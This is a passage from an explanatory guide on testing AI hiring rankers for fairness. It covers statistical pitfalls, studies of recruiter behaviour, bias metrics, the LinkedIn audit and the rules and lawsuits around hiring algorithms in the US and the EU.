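| 0.010 | −0.068 to 0.088 | −0.056 to 0.076 | Unresolved |
| 0.010 | −0.019 to 0.039 | −0.015 to 0.035 | Equivalent |
| 0.015 | 0.007 to 0.023 | 0.008 to 0.022 | Different, but equivalent within the margin |
| 0.090 | 0.061 to 0.119 | 0.065 to 0.115 | Different |

With a margin of 0.02, neither of the two middle rows would count as equivalent.

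The third row describes a real but small difference, which a large test can easily detect. In the staffing firm's example, the résumés of older, disabled women scored 0.0074 higher on average than the originals. The difference was statistically significant even after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but well within the 0.02 tolerance that Yashwant and colleagues had set. The significance is doubtful, because the test treated 500 pairs of scores from only five jobs as independent.

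Samuel and colleagues used TOST with a margin of 0.05 in their study of rerankers on Wikipedia articles, and concluded that every reranker's AWRF was equivalent to that of the search results it reordered. But this margin is two and a half times the range of average AWRF scores in the study, so the tests were likely to find equivalence whatever the rerankers did. The reported tests also compare each reranker with its starting list, so they don't directly show that reasoning and non-reasoning models are equally fair.

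No ordering of the ten applicants ranked earlier has an AWRF below 0.98, so with a margin of 0.05, even the fairest and least fair orders would count as equivalent.

It is better to base the equivalence margin on consequences. The tester might decide that losing one shortlist place in every 20 jobs is tolerable for a group, build rankings that differ by that much, and use the resulting change in the metric as the margin. The tester has to set the margin before the comparison, because almost any two rankers count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

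### Averages that hide opposite biases

Suppose half the applicants for every job are women. Ranker X puts eight women in the top ten for nursing jobs and two in the top ten for engineering jobs. Ranker Y puts five in the top ten for both. If there are equally many jobs of each kind, both rankers average five women, so a test of the averages finds no difference, even though X's rankings match the gender stereotype in both occupations.

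Averaging the distance from the target, regardless of direction, separates the two rankers. X is off by 30 percentage points on average and Y by zero. But chance alone also creates distance. If a fair coin flip decided which group got each place in the top ten, the average distance would be about 12 points, so an average of 12 isn't evidence of bias. The tester can find the right baseline by shuffling the candidates within each job many times and calculating the same measure each time.

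An average impact ratio can have a narrow interval even when the ratio varies widely between cases. In the re-analysis of the white and Black names test, the 95% interval for GritLM's average ratio was 0.759 to 0.768, but the ratios in individual cases covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

A report should show how the results vary between jobs, such as the share of jobs in which each group fell below its target. Results by occupation are worth testing separately if there are enough jobs in each occupation, and the correction for multiple testing should include these extra tests.

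### Choices made after seeing the results

A tester can find a difference between two equally fair rankers by trying enough definitions. Four values of k and three ways of dividing candidates by age give 12 possible tests. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%. The tests overlap, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%. The tester may not intend to mislead, since k = 50 can seem the obvious choice once it has produced a striking result.

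Thresholds can shift in the same way. Yashwant and colleagues warn against "threshold-shopping", or adjusting thresholds until the results look right. They recommend setting all thresholds before calculating anything and tracing every result to one fixed configuration. Their method also allows a second, more relaxed set for executives, with, for example, a tolerance of 0.04 instead of 0.02 for changes in score. They acknowledge that having two sets makes it tempting to shop between them.

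How the data is cleaned also matters. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 280 uses of datasets in 142 publications. They found that researchers often removed small groups or merged them into an "other" category, and that these choices could change both the fairness scores and which models scored best.

If the tester can't settle every definition in advance, splitting the jobs in half is a good compromise. The tester can explore one half freely to choose one value of k and one set of age bands, then test only those on the other half. This leaves half as many jobs for the final test, so it works best with a large set.

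### League tables that change on resampling

When a table lists six rankers from fairest to least fair, a tester can use the bootstrap to check whether each is really fairer than the one below it. For each resampled set of jobs, the tester ranks all the rankers again and records their places. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) sets out this procedure, which discards the extremes at both ends of each ranker's recorded places to give a range of plausible ones.

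The order is often less stable than it looks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, resampled a public league table of 173 AI models on 500 software tasks. Two models tied for first place with scores of 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed model did so in 26.4%. The team couldn't clearly separate the top 13 models. They deliberately used only 268 tasks in each resample so that the method would work when models are tied. If the leaders really are slightly better, they would keep their places somewhat more often in full-sized resamples.

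The winner's score also tends to be too high, because a model is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the leaders' scores. The same would happen in a fairness comparison. If six rankers are equally fair and each average has an independent standard error of 0.02, the best-looking one will appear about 0.025 better than it is. The chosen ranker will probably do a little worse on new jobs than it did in the comparison.

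Changing the analysis can also change the ranking. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found that its full ranking of eight models was not stable under resampling, and that switching between two defensible scoring rules changed the results of four of them.

One alternative is to give grades, as *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) did for racial bias at 97 large American employers, using an experiment with about 84,000 invented job applications. Its grading method penalized putting two employers in the wrong order four times as much as it rewarded putting them in the right order. For a single pair, it therefore placed one employer above the other only when that order was at least 80% likely to be right.

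The result was four grades. Employers with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while those with the best grade showed very little bias. The expected share of employer pairs in the wrong order was 5.2%. The grades gave limited detail, since many employers shared one and the correlation with the true order was only 0.32. Up to 1,000 applications per employer supported only four grades, which is a strong reason to doubt a complete ordering of rankers based on a few dozen jobs.

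### What a report must state

- The number of jobs, the number of candidates per job, and how many members of each group applied for each job, including combined groups such as older women.
- The main metric, target distribution, k, attention curve and age bands, when the tester fixed them, and anything that changed afterwards.
- Each ranker's version, prompt, settings and numerical precision, and the number of runs per job.
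- Any jobs, candidates or groups that the tester removed or merged, and whether this was the same for every ranker.
- What the tester resampled (jobs, candidates or original résumés), and how many times.
- Each ranker's average score for each group with a 95% interval, and how much the score varied between jobs.
- The score that random orders of the same candidates would get.
- The paired difference between each two rankers compared, with its interval and the correlation between their per-job scores.
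- The total number of tests, the correction used, and all the p-values, including those that were not significant.
- The margin for equivalence, and what it means in shortlist places or interviews.
- A range of plausible places for each ranker, or grades, if the report ranks them.
- A verdict for every comparison: different, equivalent, different but within the margin, or unresolved.

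## Using the results in shortlisting and in legal audits

A comparison of rankers ends with ordered lists, but a recruiter then reads some of the profiles and decides whom to interview. If recruiters pass over foreign candidates wherever they appear in the list, buying the ranker that did best in the comparison may not make the selection for interviews fairer.

### Equal exposure, unequal shortlists

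In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2026) asked 142 crowdworkers in Europe to act as recruiters for ten jobs each, from warehouse specialist to paediatric nurse. The researchers wrote 20 profiles per job and gave European and non-European candidates the same spread of qualifications.

The non-European candidates had names from countries such as Morocco, India and Nigeria. Half of them were long-term residents, whose profiles otherwise looked like the Europeans'. The other half were recent migrants, who had foreign employers and schools and described their experience in less common words, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative".

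Three other crowdworkers rated how well each profile fit the job, without seeing names, employers or schools. The team used the average ratings to build three orders:

- **By fitness.** The highest-rated candidate comes first.
- **Discriminatory.** Europeans and non-Europeans wait in separate queues, each sorted by rating. The next place goes to a European with a probability of 80%.
- **Positive action.** The method is the same, but the probability is 20%.

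Participants saw 10 or 20 candidates and shortlisted one or three. The team counts more than 10,000 outcomes. These must include the candidates participants did not choose, because 142 people choosing up to three candidates for each of ten jobs can make at most 4,260 choices.

The team measured disparity by subtracting the non-European selection rate from the European one and dividing by the higher of the two. When Europeans have the higher rate, this equals one minus the impact ratio, so a disparity of 0.12 corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.88.

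| Order | All tasks | Strong position bias | Weak position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| By fitness | 0.12 | 0.19 | Shown only in a chart |
| Positive action | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The order by fitness gave the two groups almost equal exposure, so it would have passed an exposure test, but participants still favoured Europeans. The discriminatory order gave Europeans more exposure, and the positive action order gave non-Europeans an advantage of about the same size. Participants clearly favoured Europeans under the discriminatory order, but favoured neither group under positive action.

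The averages are consistent with a simple explanation in which participants' own preferences produced a disparity of about 0.12, and favouring one group in the ranking raised or lowered it by about 0.1. Equal exposure was therefore the wrong target for anyone who wanted equal selection rates in this experiment.

Only the recent migrants were disadvantaged. Participants shortlisted 12% of them, compared with 18% of the long-term residents and 17% of the Europeans. A foreign name alone made no visible difference, so an identity-swap test that changed only names would probably not have detected the disadvantage.

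Foreign employers and schools may not explain the whole gap. The recent migrants' average fitness rating was 3.04 out of 5, against 3.28 for the long-term residents, although the raters couldn't see where anyone had worked or studied. Fabris and colleagues attribute the difference to the less common wording. Testing foreign employers with the usual wording would separate the two effects.

### When the order matters most

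About a quarter of all choices came from the bottom half of the list, and the share varied with the task. With no position bias, it would have been half.

| What varied | Choices from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Candidates similar in fitness / very different | 31% / 18% |
| Full profiles shown / details behind a click | 27% / 22% |
| 10 candidates / 20 candidates | 26% / 23% |
| Three to choose / one to choose | 26% / 23% |
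| No mention of AI / told that AI selected the list | 25% / 24% |

The first row probably overstates position bias, because all three orders put the better candidates of each group nearer the top. When candidates differ a lot, choosing from the top is partly good judgement. The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Fabris and colleagues then divided the tasks by how near the top of the ranking participants chose candidates. (Their description of the split reverses the labels for strong and weak position bias, but the results make sense only if strong bias means choosing from nearer the top.) When position bias was strong, Europeans filled about two thirds of the shortlist places under the discriminatory order. When it was weak, neither group had much advantage under either manipulated order.

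One proposed explanation is that recruiters consider only candidates who seem promising enough to be worth the time. On this account, a low rank and a foreign background both make a candidate seem less promising, and recruiters are more selective when they can pick only one person from 20. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited because participants' behaviour determined which tasks counted as strongly biased. Those tasks may also have differed in other ways, such as how much the candidates varied in fitness.

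The gap between two rankers' exposure scores matters more to an employer whose recruiters pick one name from a long list than to one whose recruiters read ten full profiles and pick three. Employers can also change the selection task. Fabris and colleagues recommend showing full profiles by default, asking for longer shortlists, and delaying information such as names and schools. The last recommendation is hard to combine with the first because full profiles include foreign schools and employers.

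### What recruiters assumed about the list

The team also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience and watched them shortlist candidates for three of the jobs. Some had taken part in only a few recruitment processes and one in more than 1,000.

Most of the recruiters read from the top down. Some compared later candidates with the first strong one they saw, so an early place has an influence that exposure formulas don't capture. Six considered the location or size of a candidate's previous employers, and four looked for people already living near the job. One preferred local candidates because relocation is risky and expensive. An algorithm could rank foreign candidates highly without changing any of these preferences.

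Most recruiters also wrongly guessed that the list was ordered by years of experience or number of matching skills, when it was ordered by the overall fitness rating. A recruiter who believes experience falls steadily down the list has a reason to stop reading early, so telling recruiters what the rating means could affect who gets an interview.

Four said that neither the order nor demographics would influence them. The main experiment gives some reason to doubt this, although its participants were crowdworkers, who may have relied more on keywords than recruiters do. The experiment is good evidence that equal exposure can leave selection unequal, but weaker evidence about how large the gap would be in a real company or about the effects of the milder adjustments that FA\*IR and DetGreedy make.

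### Earlier results on gender

An older experiment, *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about women on the odd-job marketplace TaskRabbit. The table shows the share of participants' picks that were women when they chose four people from lists of three women and seven men, sorted in three ways.

| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit | Random | DetGreedy |
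|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | First | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving assistance | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

DetGreedy helped most with first choices. But the random order produced more than half of the improvement, averaged over the three jobs, so much of the benefit came from removing the disadvantage in TaskRabbit's order. The researchers looked for lists with most of the women near the bottom, so the improvement would probably be smaller on typical lists.

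Candidates' records also limited the effect of ranking order on who was chosen. In one set of candidates for moving assistance, the women and men had similar records, and DetGreedy raised the women's share of the four choices from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another, the men had completed many more jobs, and the women's share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. Some participants said they favoured one gender for one job and compensated in the next.

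In both experiments, changing the order changed who got chosen, though readers' preferences limited the effect. Recruiters can also make a list fairer. According to a summary by the research group NERDS of *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, a 2026 study of a real recruitment platform by Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers, the lists recruiters found by searching were fairer by gender than the lists from AI matching. The fairest lists came from recruiters who first went through the AI's recommendations and then searched for more people. An employer may therefore get a fairer result by changing how recruiters use a ranker than by replacing it.

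### Bias scores that don't predict selection

Even without a human reader, a bias score can fail to predict who makes the shortlist. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested this on ten open language models and two tasks.

In the first task, the models judged whether invented résumés fit one of four jobs. Each pool had one candidate from each of eight groups, covering men and women with white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries, with ten essays per group in each pool. The team repeatedly simulated an employer or examiner who picks the candidates with the highest scores, then checked how well several bias metrics predicted the gaps in selection between groups.

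- The **average score gap** subtracts one group's mean score from another's.
- The **Jensen–Shannon divergence** and the **earth mover's distance** measure how different the two groups' distributions of scores are.
- The **rank-biserial correlation** compares every possible pair with one member from each group. It is the share of pairs that the first group wins minus the share that it loses.

The table gives the correlation between each metric and the actual gaps, where 1 is perfect prediction. The "Qualified" columns cover only qualified candidates. An asterisk marks correlations that the team couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

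| Metric | Résumés, all | Résumés, qualified | Essays, all | Essays, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gap | 0.13* | −0.02* | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19* |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09* | −0.06* | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average score gap gave the team almost no information about who would get the job. For example, suppose three men score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and three women score 0.97, 0.96 and 0.44. Both groups average 0.79, but an employer with two places takes the two highest scorers, who are both men. The man scores higher in six of the nine possible man-woman pairs and lower in three, so the rank-biserial correlation is 0.33 in the men's favour.

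The models' résumé scores were bunched near the top with some extreme low values, much like those in the example. The essay scores were more evenly spread, which is probably why the average score gap worked better for them.

The wrong metric could also lead an employer to choose a more biased model. When the team ranked the ten models by fairness, the common metrics often placed more biased models above less biased ones. These metrics also underestimated the disadvantage to white women in the résumé task.

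The rank-biserial correlation is the pairwise metric from the ten-applicant example, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where 0 is fair. Its success in this study is partly to be expected, because the simulated employer also chose by comparing candidates' scores. The study is strong evidence against relying on average score gaps, but it can't show that the rank-biserial correlation predicts what recruiters will do. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and most were small.

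### What LinkedIn's live search revealed

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, auditors used a basic recruiter account to collect rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches between December 2024 and May 2025, without LinkedIn's knowledge. Some searches were simple job titles. For others, a language model turned real job advertisements into detailed searches, which the auditors narrowed until each returned fewer than 1,000 people.

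The auditors inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with a manual check 95% of the time. They were much less confident in their race labels, so the main analysis concerns gender.

In nearly every detailed search, women's share of the first 25 places was below the target, which was their share of everyone the search returned. The gap had almost disappeared by about the hundredth place, but a recruiter may never read that far.

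LinkedIn had reported an average MinSkew of −0.011 for the top 100 after it introduced DetGreedy, meaning the worst-off group had about 99% of its target. The auditors found significantly worse values in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100. They allowed for the fact that no list can match a target exactly in its first few places. Errors in the gender labels could explain some of the difference, but random errors would have made men look under-represented in some searches and women in others.

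The audit concludes that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings by group, because the gap shrinks further down the list. This is weak evidence, since the gap shrinks in any ranking as the list approaches the full pool. The audit also can't show why women ranked lower. LinkedIn's score combines how well someone fits a search with how likely they are to respond to a recruiter, so a benchmark that measures merit only by fit would omit part of what determines the ranking.

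The auditors repeated many searches over five days and calculated churn, the share of a group's members in the top 25 or 50 on the first day who were no longer there on a later day. Churn was about seven percentage points higher for women than for men, so for every 14 women listed on the first day, roughly one more dropped out than would have at the men's rate.

A benchmark that ranks a fixed pool once can't detect this instability. Running the same ranker on the same pool every day would show whether its scores fluctuate more for one group, but it wouldn't capture changes in who is available or what recruiters have clicked on. The auditors couldn't separate these causes either, so some of the women who disappeared may have found jobs.

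### The four-fifths rule

Under a rule of thumb in American federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still be unlawful if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it involves very few people.

The impact ratio is unreliable for small shortlists. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply and ten get an interview. If six are men and four are women, the ratio is 0.67, so only an even split meets the 0.8 threshold. A random ranking would miss it about 74% of the time. The employer needs to combine results from many jobs before the ratio means much, and check that opposite biases in different jobs don't cancel out.

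Under the guidelines, employers should keep records by sex, race and ethnic group. The guidelines don't apply to the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, and they don't require records of citizenship or LGBTQ+ status. An employer can calculate the same ratio for those groups only if it has labels identifying their members.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, probably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Title VII would still apply without them, but employers would lose the official threshold.

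In July 2026 the administration also moved to end the yearly demographic reports that tens of thousands of private employers send the EEOC (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). Ending them would leave employers with one less reason to record their workers' sex and race.

### Local Law 144 and scores above the median

New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace hiring and promotion decisions. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

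For tools that score candidates, the audit calculates a scoring rate for each group, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio compares these rates. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) applies this method to Eightfold's Match Score, which Eightfold's own researchers compared with language models. Eightfold did the testing, and BABL AI reviewed it.

The scoring rate was 62.4% for women and 59.9% for men. The summary lists an impact ratio of 0.932 for men, but dividing the two rates gives 0.96. The lowest ratio for any combination of gender and race was 0.907, for Asian women, so every group passed the four-fifths rule.

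No more than half of all applications can score above their own median, yet nearly every published rate is above 60%. One possible reason is that Eightfold counted scores equal to the median as above it, which would be common on a scale with steps of 0.5. Another is that it included applications with unknown gender or race when calculating the median, and that these applications scored lower.

Results at a median cut-off, which selects about half the candidates, are a poor guide to a short interview list. Impact ratios usually fall as an employer selects fewer people, so a ranker could pass the four-fifths rule at the median and fail it on the shortlist.

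The audit also left out 53 million applications because the applicant's gender was unknown, and kept 21 million, so the result may not hold for most applicants. The data combine applications for many jobs, which could hide opposite biases in different jobs.

BABL AI lists age, disability, citizenship status, national origin and sexual orientation among the attributes it didn't test. A ranker could therefore pass a Local Law 144 audit while placing every applicant over 50 at the bottom.

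Enforcement is another weakness. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but a state audit in December 2025 faulted the city's enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting people, or for analysing and filtering job applications, as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document their tests, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign trained people to that oversight, monitor the systems, keep their logs, and tell applicants that the systems are in use.

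The Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and no list of groups that every test must compare. EU employment law prohibits discrimination by sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, so a provider that checks only gender would struggle to argue that it had looked for all the relevant biases. The main equality directives don't cover different treatment based on nationality, although other EU rules protect citizens of member states.

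As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current text for the date that applies.

| Rule | Groups that a test must compare | Groups it can leave out | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Sex, race and ethnic group | Age, disability, citizenship, LGBTQ+ status | 0.8, as a rule of thumb |
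| Local Law 144 | Sex, race and ethnic group, and their combinations | Age, disability, citizenship, LGBTQ+ status | None |
| EU AI Act | No fixed list | Depends on the risks the provider identifies | None |

### The case against Workday

The main American lawsuit over ranking software covers age and disability, two of the attributes that these audits leave out. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers that used its products rejected him more than 100 times. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim that the tools disproportionately harm protected groups. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its software evaluates qualifications.

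In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law continue, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. In September the applicants asked the court to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability.

More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse the class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments, several of which concern problems that any fairness comparison faces:

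- **No age labels.** Workday says that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the data that the applicants obtained from the company doesn't include it.
- **No record of ranking.** The company says that there is no evidence that its AI scored or ranked most of the 15,000.
- **No single ranker.** The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer decides which to switch on and how to configure them.
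- **Similar outcomes without the features.** The applicants describe rejection or silence both from 112 employers that used one of the features and from nearly 500 that didn't.

The last argument is a weak test of bias. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly describe rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The argument about missing age data is stronger, because nobody can calculate those rates without that data.

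The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It hasn't decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged anyone.

### Whether a benchmark result counts as evidence

An American disparate-impact case under Title VII can have three stages. The applicant first shows a disparity, and the employer then defends the practice as job-related and necessary. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its needs with less harm to the group.

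A benchmark is usually weak evidence at the first stage, because the legal question is what happened to real applicants. It is more useful if its candidate pool resembles the employer's applicants and the employer used the same version of the ranker with the same settings. Even then, it can't show that a recruiter followed the ranking.

A comparison of rankers could be much more persuasive at the third stage. Suppose two rankers order the same applicants and identify qualified people equally well, but one gives women an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other 0.75. This result is direct evidence that a less harmful alternative existed. An employer that had seen it and still bought the second ranker would need a good explanation. Federal age discrimination law has no comparable third stage. An employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, so the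 same comparison would carry less weight in a case about older applicants.

A common-pool comparison can't normally replace the audit required by New York City's Local Law 144. The city's rules call for historical data from the tool's use and allow test data only when there isn't enough of it. In that case, the audit summary must explain how the auditor obtained or generated the test data. An employer's own staff also can't act as the independent auditor. But the comparison can cover age, disability and short cut-offs, which the required audit omits.

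The EU AI Act requires providers to describe in their technical documentation how they tested for potentially discriminatory effects, and they can include benchmark results there. A good score does not prove that the system complies, particularly if the pool contained no disabled candidates or nobody over 55.

The result applies only to the system that the tester ran, so the tester should keep everything needed to repeat the comparison when the vendor changes the model. The employer should also record whom its recruiters shortlist from each group, because selection may remain unequal even if the ranker passes every test.
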